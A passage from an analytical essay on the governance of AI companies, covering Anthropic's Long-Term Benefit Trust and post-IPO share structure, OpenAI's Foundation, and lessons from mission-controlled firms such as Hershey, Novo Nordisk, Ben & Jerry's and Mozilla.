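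Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. OpenAI's nonprofit board also elects its own members. The short terms make it easy to replace an inactive trustee, but they also let a majority drop a trustee who disagrees with it.

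*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety among the trust's fields of expertise.

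The fifth trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). OpenAI lost a director in the same way when Fidji Simo became an executive there. A ban on financial stakes does not stop trustees from hoping for a well-paid job at the company.

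NDTV Profit points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The trustees would have to rely on their directors to do it, and replace any who refused. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the registration statement the company filed on 26 October, before selling shares, gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. By contrast, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions.

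These accounts are compatible if the trust blocks actions through the directors it chooses. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning presumably gives the trustees time to press their directors to stop the action.

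### The seven seats

| Director | Background | Who controls the seat since the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | The founders |
| Daniela Amodei | President, co-founder and chair of the board | The founders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic | The founders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | The trust |
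| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; former White House official | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant in October 2026 | | The trust |

The vacancy began when Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trustees had not replaced him by early October, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, published on the first day of trading in November, lists only six directors. Narasimhan had joined in April, so directors chosen by the trust seem to have outnumbered the others for less than two months.

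With six directors, the three the trust chose could only tie with the other three. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over whether to delay a model, Dario Amodei would have decided. He would presumably have lost his casting vote on a motion to dismiss him, but a tied motion would normally fail. Reports on the listing do not say whether Anthropic kept the tie-breaking rule, which would matter much less with all seven seats filled. Empty seats at OpenAI made it possible to dismiss Altman in 2023, whereas an empty seat at Anthropic makes it harder to dismiss the chief executive. The trustees can fill that seat whenever they agree on a candidate.

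The three directors chosen by the trust have plenty of experience running large companies, but none is an AI safety specialist. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The two executives on the board presumably know the most about Anthropic's models, so the committee needs its own access to the company's safety researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair given the directors it has chosen.

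The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect do. Narasimhan has about 176,000 shares, worth $14.6 million at the offering price of $83. Hastings and Liddell each had stock units worth about $780,000 at that price. Before the sale, Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million more, and a charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in up to $300 million. These sums weaken the case that the trust keeps safety decisions away from people who gain when the share price rises, though they may be small beside the directors' other wealth.

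### What the share sale gave the founders

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust still elects four of seven directors after the listing. The listing mainly affects the other three seats.

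Public investors bought Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A single Class F share carries the remaining 50.1%, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. The seven co-founders hold that share through Founder LLC, in which each of them has one vote, so any four of them can together win almost any general shareholder vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders.

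Before the sale, holders of preferred stock elected Razavi. The founders' share now decides elections to every seat that the trust does not control, so investors have lost the one seat they used to fill. All seven founders also hold senior jobs at Anthropic, so managers now decide who fills three seats on the board that supervises them.

Anthropic defended the plan to investors by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which somewhat reduces the incentive to put profit first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* also notes that the plan spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated it in Elon Musk. But the seven have worked together for years and two are siblings, so they may be less likely to restrain one another than strangers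 would be.

The founders' share lasts until Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days in a row. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition then begins, after which the company cancels the share without payment. Until then, two of three founders would be enough to direct 50.1% of the votes.

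Once the share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Shareholders could vote on only about a third of the seats each year. If the trust had also lost its power by then, a hostile buyer would need two annual elections to win a majority. The delay would also protect directors who deserved to lose their seats. The trust would probably be less affected, because it can remove the directors it elects.

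#### An exemption that helps management

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect a majority of its board. Controlled companies are exempt from some of the exchange's usual rules, including the one that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's power should make the board more independent of management, but it has also allowed an executive to help propose directors.

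The effect may be modest, because the trustees make the final choice for their four seats, but it would be larger if they relied on the committee to find candidates. The rest of the board follows stricter standards. A second article in Financial Express reports that a majority of directors are independent, as are all members of the audit and pay committees. OpenAI's memorandum with California goes further and requires every member of OpenAI's nominating committee to be independent.

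### Who can end the trust's power

The lawyers who designed the trust let shareholders change it without the trustees' consent, by a supermajority vote whose threshold would rise as the trust gained seats. There is a good argument for such a provision, because five trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise control a majority of the board forever, however badly they did it. But the trust should be able to resist shareholders, and trustees may hesitate to annoy people who can remove them.

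How serious this is depends on how large a vote is needed and whose votes count. Longterm Wiki, a database with automated fact-checks, lists a vote of 75% of certain voting shares as one of two routes available before November 2025, but marks that entry, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, as only partly confirmed. In October 2026, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

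The listing seems to have moved this power towards the people who run the company. thezvi reads the registration statement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Other employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Early critics of the trust worried that large investors such as Amazon and Google might reach the supermajority alone. Those two now hold mainly Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one, so they seem less of a threat to the trust than the founders do.

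Four days before Anthropic published its registration statement, Bilanz described the trust's terms as undisclosed. The filing then disclosed the powers of each class of share, the conditions that end the founders' control, and the trustees' lack of authority over management. In early October, the trust agreement and a voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed were still not public. loops notes that the voting agreement might oblige the trustees to elect particular people. If it did, the trust would be less independent than it appears, so Anthropic has a good reason to publish both documents in full.

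Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who does not share its mission acquires the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, though these leave them a great deal of discretion, as at any Delaware PBC.

The trustees answer to few people. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that the trust agreement could be enforced by the company and groups of long-standing stockholders, whom the trust is supposed to hold in check. Anthropic has no charitable parent for an attorney general to supervise, so the public has no obvious representative who could demand that negligent trustees do their job.

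### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the company's board | Seven seats, with six directors named in November 2026 | Nine directors |
| Executives who vote on it | Two, one of them the chair | One |
| Body that chooses directors | A trust with five seats, which elects four directors | A foundation with eleven directors, which appoints all nine |
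| Overlap between the two bodies | None | Nine people |
| AI safety specialists | None on the trust or among the directors it chose | Two on the Foundation's board, who only observe at the company |
| Others who can replace directors | The founders, for the three seats outside the trust's control | Shareholders, by a two-thirds vote and within a yearly limit |
| Power to stop a model's release | None directly; the trust must act through directors | The Foundation's safety committee can stop it |

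Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the board they elect than OpenAI's nonprofit is, but the nonprofit has stronger powers. Because the trustees don't sit on Anthropic's board, one who distrusts the chief executive can vote to replace directors without risking a board seat or having to face them at the next meeting. The trustees are also further from the company's daily business, so they may not notice a problem until a director they elected tells them. OpenAI's safety committee can act on a single dangerous model, while Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade or replace directors before its release.

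Having two Anthropic executives on the board is not necessarily a weakness, since research supports having a second insider. That research mostly favours insiders who do not depend on the chief executive, though, and Daniela Amodei is his sister. Her own stake and her vote in Founder LLC give her some independence, but she is unlikely to contradict him in front of the other directors.

### A strong check or a weak one?

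If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei had misled the board about a dangerous model, they could fill the empty seat and replace any of their other directors who disagreed, so that four of the seven directors would vote to dismiss him. The founders could not block this, because their 50.1% share carries no vote on the trust's directors, and neither could any investor. The best argument for the trust is that people with no shares and no seats on the board can change who runs the company. Executives may also take the trustees' advice more seriously because they have this power, even if they never use it.

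The obstacle would be the same one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The other founders run parts of Anthropic including computing, science and interpretability research, and could threaten to leave with much of the staff. If thezvi is right, they could also formally overrule the trust by joining with employees, whereas OpenAI's employees could only threaten to resign. A chief executive whom the staff distrusted would be much easier to remove, but the trust would be less necessary in that case.

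Anthropic's spending commitments would add to the pressure. At the end of September, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. The company warned investors that it might delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its mission, but thezvi thinks the filing understates how much it would sacrifice for safety. If directors held back a major model for six months, the great expense would test the company's commitment to its mission.

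Sceptics can also point to the lack of much public evidence that the trust has opposed Anthropic's management. It has appointed directors, but the appointments do not show whether those directors or the trustees have ever changed a decision that the founders wanted to make. Kolter has at least testified that OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a model to be delayed. Anthropic says the trustees advise its leaders privately on major decisions, so they may have had similar influence. Without an example, outsiders cannot tell whether executives listen to the trust or whether it has never disagreed with them.

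## What has happened at older companies with mission-driven control?

Trusts, foundations and mission-minded boards controlled companies long before OpenAI existed. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey has needed three agreements with its regulator since 2002. The foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk replaced most of the company's outside directors in late 2025. The independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's fought the company's owner for more than four years and lost. Danish research suggests that foundation-owned companies usually perform about as well as others. But most of them can serve their owners' missions by making money, which is not always true of AI developers.

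### Hershey's attempted sale

Milton Hershey and his wife founded a boarding school for poor children in 1909, and a trust pays for it. The trust holds about 30% of the Hershey Company's shares but more than three quarters of the votes (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*). Its trustees choose their own successors and elect the company's directors, and public shareholders can't outvote them.

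In July 2002 the trustees announced that they wanted to sell Hershey, because more than half of the school's money depended on it. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, sued to stop them, arguing that a sale would eliminate local jobs, and won a preliminary injunction. In September the trustees gave up, although the chewing gum maker Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion. Ten of the 17 trustees voted to stop the sale, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*, which relays a New York Times report. The trust's board was nearly three times the size of OpenAI's in 2023, but like OpenAI's, it reversed itself quickly under outside pressure.

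Klick and Sitkoff estimated the cost of the trust's control with an event study, which measures how much of a share price change ordinary market movements don't explain. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale, an unexplained gain of more than 25%, and lost nearly 12% when the trustees abandoned the sale. The researchers concluded that blocking it had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion in total. The trust's share of the loss was about $850 million, or roughly $67,000 for every resident of the town of Hershey.

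These figures come from a single company, and they probably overstate how badly the trustees had overseen it. Buyers often pay extra to control even a well-run company, and Klick and Sitkoff accept that investors may have expected a buyer to overpay. An overpayment would have helped the school at the expense of the buyer's shareholders, so society would have gained nothing. Even so, the trustees turned down a large sum that they could have spent on poor children, under pressure from the official responsible for protecting the charity.

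### Hershey's agreements with the attorney general

The attorney general's office made an agreement with the Hershey Trust in 2003 to limit self-dealing. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016), critics said questionable spending continued after this agreement and after a second one in 2013.

The 2013 agreement followed an investigation that began partly because the trust had bought a golf course next to the school. According to Hershey Trust Company (2013), the attorney general's office found too little evidence to establish that anyone had breached a duty. The office imposed no penalties. By 2016 it was concerned that trustees had broken the pay limits they had agreed to in 2013. Fernandez (2016) reports in *Attorney General, Hershey Trust reach tentative deal* that the board had spent millions of dollars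 investigating itself. The office and the trust then reached a third agreement, which the office described in a press release published by FOX43, *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016).

| Subject | 2013 agreement | 2016 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | "Best efforts" to find people who know about at-risk children, residential education, finance and property | The same clause continues |
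| Length of service | No limit announced | Ten years, with one possible extra year; five named trustees must retire by the end of 2017 |
| Pay | A substantial cut, based on an outside study | $110,000 a year, or $80,000 for trustees also on the board of the chocolate company or the resort company |
| Seats on related boards | New limits on serving on several Hershey boards | At most three trustees on the chocolate company's board; nobody on all three Hershey boards |
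| New trustees | No notice announced | The attorney general gets each candidate's résumé 30 days before the election |

The clause on expertise is the weakest of these terms, because a board that looks for a specialist in child welfare but elects another financier can still say that it used its best efforts. The attorney general renewed the clause in 2016 without making it stricter. The ten-year limit is much easier to enforce, because it only requires checking how long each member has served. It also had a quick effect, as the trust expected to appoint up to nine new members by the end of 2017, its biggest overhaul in more than a decade, according to Fortune's *The Hershey Trust Will Discuss a Major Board Overhaul This Week* (2016).

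The benefit to the school's mission is less clear. In the mid-2000s the trust had $8.8 billion and educated about 1,700 children, or roughly $5.2 million for each child. By 2016 it had $12 billion and about 2,000 pupils, or $6 million each. In 2020 the attorney general was still pressing the trustees to spend more on education (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *AG Shapiro Comments on Hershey Trust Proposal to Serve More Children*, 2020). The trustees had by then proposed a programme for younger children, but his pressure may have contributed as much to that as the new members did.

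Few other people could have applied such pressure. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled in *In re Milton Hershey School* (2006) that the school's alumni association could not challenge the trustees in court. In a passage quoted by the Capital Research Center, the court said the trust did not provide for a "shadow board" of graduates. OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are supposed to be all of humanity, would presumably find it even harder to bring a case.

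### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, and employees elect some of the others. In 2025 the company was losing customers to its American competitor Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than half from their 2024 peak. In May it announced that its chief executive would leave and that Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, would attend board meetings as an observer.

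In October 2025 the company announced that its board and the Foundation could not agree on how many directors to replace. The board wanted to add some new skills while keeping continuity, and the Foundation wanted faster and wider change. The chair, Helge Lund, and six other outside directors stepped down, and in November the shareholders elected Sørensen to replace Lund. The Foundation could decide the election because its shares carry a large majority of the votes.

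It is too early to say whether the new board is better. In February 2026 the company forecast that sales would fall that year, but it attributed this largely to lower prices and stronger competition, both of which began before the directors changed. A new drug also takes far longer than a year to develop.

The episode shows that a foundation can replace a company's board without a revolt like the one at OpenAI. This was easier than dismissing a popular chief executive, because the recently appointed chief executive stayed and the staff had no departing leader to follow. The Foundation's chair also had little reason to protect the departing directors, who were not his colleagues on the Foundation's board. But Sørensen now chairs both boards, so if the company does badly under him, the Foundation will have to judge its own chair.

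### How Danish foundation-owned companies perform

Foundations control many large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the research on these companies as mixed but fairly positive. Most studies find that they perform as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more long-term stability. There is less evidence about social benefits, but it suggests that these companies do at least as well as others.

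Three Danish studies have examined companies owned by foundations. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared companies listed in Copenhagen and found that the foundation-owned ones did no worse than the rest. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) examined more than 100 foundation-owned companies during the 2000s and found that they performed better when there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the business, which depended partly on the extent to which the same people ran both.

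These results are surprising, because foundation boards usually choose their own members and answer to no shareholders. One possible explanation is that such boards can plan further ahead. Another is that founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already stable and profitable, which would also help to explain why these companies last longer. The research is therefore better evidence that a self-perpetuating owner need not ruin a company than that such an owner improves it.

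The finding on managerial distance is the most useful for OpenAI, whose two boards overlap almost completely. But it is only a correlation between distance and financial performance, and a foundation may find it easier to keep its distance from a company that is doing well.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give primary responsibility for the ice cream maker's social mission and the integrity of its brand to a board it did not control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives a detailed account of what followed. Independent directors held nine of the board's eleven seats. They chose their own successors, and only they could remove an independent director. Unilever filled the other two seats, controlled finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive.

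For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008, according to the independent directors, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Vermont after they objected. In 2021, the board decided the company should stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. The company announced in July that it would not renew the licence of its manufacturer in Israel. Israeli law bars a company from refusing to sell in particular places, so leaving the territories would have meant leaving Israel too. The chief executive included a promise to stay in Israel in the announcement, and the board publicly disowned that promise.

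At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by the Israeli licensee by giving him permanent rights to the business there, against the directors' wishes. The directors sued Unilever and won some concessions, including a promise to buy from or support Palestinian almond farmers. The amount was later set at $2 million a year for at least ten years. In 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had broken its settlement with them, which Unilever denied.

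In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years of service, including those already in office. The limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. Magnum said it would choose a new independent chair, who would then appoint the other independent directors. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

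### Can directors who override investors do too much?

Fried and Reiter argue that a board like OpenAI's may do too much for its mission, as well as too little by giving in to investors, which is the usual worry. A company can reward ordinary directors when profits rise, but it cannot reward directors for pursuing a social mission well, because there is no comparable measure of benefit to society. If nobody can vote them out either, they face few consequences for their mistakes. They may then harm both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

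Fried and Reiter think this happened at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes by dismissing Altman, apparently at least partly for safety reasons. After he returned, Sutskever and Murati left to start potential competitors, and Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. They also think the danger remains under the 2025 structure, because the company's directors can still put the mission before profit and must do so on safety questions.

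They do not expect another crisis soon, because the current directors were presumably chosen to behave differently and competitors would take up any project that OpenAI abandoned. They expect the risk to grow later, because nobody can predict who will hold the seats in 20 years. They propose letting a large majority of investors dismiss such directors. They cite Anthropic's trust as an example, although Anthropic's share sale has since given its founders and employees much of the say.

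The Ben & Jerry's case supports the argument fairly well, but less strongly than Fried and Reiter suggest. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value, or about 7%, around the time of the announcement, but it had also published disappointing results, and journalists at the time attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. The directors failed to end sales in Israel, but they won money for causes they considered part of their mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that the boycott fell within the company's historical mission. If they are right, the directors caused trouble by going beyond their mission, and a clearer limit on their powers might have prevented it. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

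The argument is weaker for OpenAI. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety did not cause Altman's dismissal, and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the most safety-minded, testified that she had wanted him to stay. The weekend of the dismissal was very bad for investors, but those who kept their stakes did extremely well afterwards. Since then there has been more evidence of the opposite problem, as no director is known to have intervened before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

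#### How much can three companies prove?

Fried and Reiter find only three companies that combine outside investors with self-appointed directors whose mission could sharply conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have no outside investors. By May 2026 the three companies had operated this way for about 35 years in total, with two breakdowns. If breakdowns happen at a constant rate, the 95% confidence range for that rate runs from one every five years to one every 150 years. The uncertainty is greater than this range suggests, because Fried and Reiter defined the group after two of the three companies had had breakdowns.

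Fried and Reiter have a good reason to exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, even though including them would make the record look better. Hershey's trustees need the company's dividends to run a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs money for medical research, so higher profits generally help both owners fund their missions. The collapse of either company would be a disaster for its owner's mission, whereas Toner could argue in 2023 that OpenAI's destruction might be consistent with its mission. Most of the Danish companies resemble Novo Nordisk in this respect, so their steady performance is weak evidence of how OpenAI's directors would behave if safety became very expensive.

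However, the Hershey case also counts against part of Fried and Reiter's explanation. The trust's mission conflicted little with profit, yet Klick and Sitkoff estimate that its control lowered the share price by about a fifth. Regulators also spent years trying to curb trustees' pay and self-dealing. The trustees seem to have caused these problems because hardly anyone could replace them, whatever their mission was. OpenAI's investors and the public therefore have reason to worry about a self-perpetuating board even when safety and profit don't conflict.

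Fried and Reiter also argue that one cautious AI developer does little good, because less cautious competitors will do what it refuses to. This argument is persuasive about a decision never to build a certain kind of model, but much less so about accidents that a developer causes itself, such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's directors could have prevented that attack whatever its competitors were doing.

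### What carries over to AI developers

The clearest lesson about membership is that it may help to limit how many people sit on both boards. Pennsylvania allows only three Hershey trustees on the chocolate company's board, while every director of OpenAI's company also sits on the Foundation's board. A limit of three at OpenAI would require most of the company's directors to come from outside the Foundation. The Danish finding on managerial distance supports such a limit, and Novo Nordisk's Foundation probably found it easier to remove directors who were not its own members. But Fried and Reiter point out that directors with no role at the Foundation may care less about its mission. OpenAI could reduce this risk by choosing people with a record of putting safety first, and the Foundation could replace them if they stopped doing so.

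Term limits are useful, but it matters who imposes them. Hershey's regulator used one to remove trustees after repeated complaints, but Magnum's removed its subsidiary's most persistent critic. A nonprofit-controlled developer would do better to set a limit in advance, apply it to every director, and stagger departures so that no single event empties the board. The company and its executives should not be able to change the limit.

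Expertise rules should require a result that outsiders can check. A promise to use "best efforts" to recruit AI safety specialists would probably do as little as the similar promise at Hershey. A requirement that at least two members of the safety committee have tested advanced AI models would be harder to evade. Regulators could also ask to be notified of new committee members, as Pennsylvania does for new trustees, though the Hershey sale suggests that an elected attorney general may have aims other than the charity's mission.

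Ben & Jerry's directors also needed someone who understood how Unilever could bypass them. They controlled the mission, but Unilever appointed the chief executive and held enough of the rights to settle with the Israeli licensee over their objections. An experienced commercial lawyer might have warned them of this before they made the decision public. OpenAI's safety committee has stronger formal powers, but it too depends on the company, which runs the tests, employs the staff and might dispute what counts as a safety decision. At least one committee member should know the contracts and the company well enough to see how executives could bypass a veto.

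## Would other reforms do more than changing who sits on the board?

Other reforms could do more than appointing new directors, but nearly all of them depend on directors who are willing to act. Separate boards, mandatory safety committees, publicly chosen directors, independent staff and outside auditors would mostly give directors better information or fewer conflicts of interest. Staff who work only for the nonprofit seem the most promising option for OpenAI, because they would cost little and the Foundation could hire them without a new law.

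### Why new directors may change little

New directors at OpenAI join an organisation where nearly the same people govern the nonprofit and the company, investors supply the capital, and employees own shares. Judith Bell works for the San Francisco Foundation, a charity in a coalition that monitors OpenAI. She says the nonprofit and the company are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

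Bret Taylor, the chair, presents the link as an advantage because the Foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds. He is right, but the link also makes caution expensive. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so a safety delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation $13 billion, more than half of the $25 billion it has pledged to health and "AI resilience". The directors would not lose the money personally, but they would have less to spend on causes they care about.

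The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies tend to shed their social commitments. For example, a bidder that plans to raise a company's profits by polluting can offer a high price for its shares. Each small shareholder knows that one sale hardly affects the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Directors who want to keep control may therefore start polluting before anyone makes a bid.

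*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders but gave large stakes to "superstakeholders", the employees and computing suppliers who have more power over the companies than shareholders do. An unhappy shareholder can only sell or complain, but researchers can stop the company from working by resigning, as can a cloud provider by withdrawing its servers.

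Owning shares also changes what employees want. Salaried staff usually prefer a stable company, because they can lose their jobs if a gamble fails. AI researchers who own shares have a lot to gain from a gamble, and less to lose because they can easily find other jobs. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. According to the chapter, when the board dismissed Altman, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero.

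This account fits the reversal of 2023 well, although the chapter says it can only speculate about what happened. The account is less convincing about employees' motives. Fan and Nguyen describe safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 because they believed it had repeatedly failed to address their concerns, and those researchers presumably owned shares too. Employees can therefore threaten to leave in support of safety as well as profit, though each departure over safety leaves fewer people inside to object.

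### Why it still matters who the directors are

Directors decide whether to use the powers they have. OpenAI had the same legal structure in early 2023, when nine directors kept Altman, and in November, when four of the remaining six dismissed him. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) points out that OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. Somebody has to judge whether a rival meets those conditions, and a board that never wants to stop will always decide that it doesn't.

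Directors can also reduce the pressures they face. The Harvard chapter suggests paying employees partly in shares whose number depends on safety. After three years, for example, they would receive more shares if the company had met its safety goals and fewer if it had had accidents. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great influence over everyone's pay, and that some dangers may appear long after the shares have been paid out. It argues that an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be a more trustworthy referee than a board that might itself drift towards profit.

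A developer that could raise more money as debt could pay staff and suppliers in cash and give away fewer shares. The chapter describes bonds that a company need not repay if it meets social goals, and cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon their mission, which would lose existing shareholders money. But few investors want such terms, and a leading AI developer needs far more capital than those few are likely to provide. It would be easier for directors to buy computing from several suppliers than to raise money this way, and then no single supplier could shut the company down.

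### Separate boards for the nonprofit and the company

INSEAD Knowledge criticised OpenAI's structure in 2023 for putting a company inside a nonprofit without giving each its own mission, board and fiduciary duties. OpenAI now has two boards, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the boards had different members, the Foundation's directors could judge the company's decisions without having helped make them.

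One example is Mozilla, which has a charity, the Mozilla Foundation, at the top. Since June 2026, a new nonprofit beneath the Foundation, Mozilla.org, has owned the operating companies, including Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla says the Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's directors. The table compares the directors Mozilla lists for each organisation with OpenAI's.

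| Pair of boards | Directors on each | Directors on both |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation and Mozilla.org | 6 and 9 | 5 |
| Mozilla.org and Mozilla Corporation | 9 and 6 | 2 |
| Mozilla Foundation and Mozilla Corporation | 6 and 6 | 1 |
| OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's company | 11 and 9 | 9 |

Mozilla's two nonprofits share many directors with each other, but few with the browser company. Mozilla coordinates the organisations through a monthly council of their top executives, so a nonprofit can avoid the fragmented governance that OpenAI fears without putting the same directors on its own board and its company's.

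The separation is not complete, however. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla.org, is the only person on both the Foundation's and the Corporation's boards. Unless he abstains, he helps the Foundation choose most of the directors who supervise him. Mozilla.org also pays the Foundation an annual grant, so the charity at the top relies on money from an organisation it is supposed to oversee. Mozilla lists Mitchell Baker as a former chair of the Foundation and chief executive of the Corporation, so the two bodies also shared a leader in the past.

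Mozilla is also weak evidence about financial pressure, because it has no outside investors demanding returns. The Novo Nordisk Foundation now shares its chair with the company it controls, although critics of OpenAI in the Chronicle praise the foundation's board as fully independent.

Bell prefers the model of California's health foundations. When nonprofit insurers in the state became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations with their own boards, such as the California Endowment. This protected the money, but the new foundations were set up to make grants, not to control insurers. If OpenAI copied the model fully, its Foundation would become more independent but lose its power over AI safety.

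Separate boards would require more good directors, who are hard to find. *Mozilla adds 4 new directors from diverse backgrounds to its nonprofit board* (MacLellan, 2023) reports that Mozilla took six months to recruit four directors for its Foundation when it was looking for expertise in AI and experience with the communities AI would affect. A separate Foundation board would also see less of OpenAI's daily business. The Harvard chapter cites research suggesting that foundation-owned companies do well when foundation directors are separate from managers but still think of themselves as the company's owners. Directors who were separate but didn't think like owners might never notice a problem, so separating the boards makes it more important that the nonprofit's board is capable.

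### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen want states to require a board committee of AI safety experts. They accept that this would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but consider the danger serious enough to justify the expense. In their view, federal orders, Senate proposals and lawsuits had left the governance of these companies largely untouched.

The law would change less at OpenAI than elsewhere. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can already stop a release, which the proposed committee could not do, so the law would mainly add a requirement that every member be an expert. The law would matter more at a developer with no nonprofit or trust above it, where directors may have no particular duty to consider safety.

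State law may be the wrong way to impose the requirement. A US company generally follows the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, so a company that disliked the requirement could reincorporate in another state to avoid it. A federal disclosure rule would be harder to avoid and much cheaper. The federal regulation that Fan and Nguyen use as a model is largely a disclosure rule. It requires listed companies to say whether they have audit, pay and nominating committees, and to identify any members who are not independent. A similar rule for safety committees would at least let outsiders see who sits on them.

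Two other features of the audit committee are worth copying. It approves the outside auditor's work in advance and sets up a procedure for employees' complaints about accounting. A safety committee with the same powers would choose its own evaluator and hear directly from worried researchers. Otherwise, it could meet every legal requirement while relying on executives for all its information.

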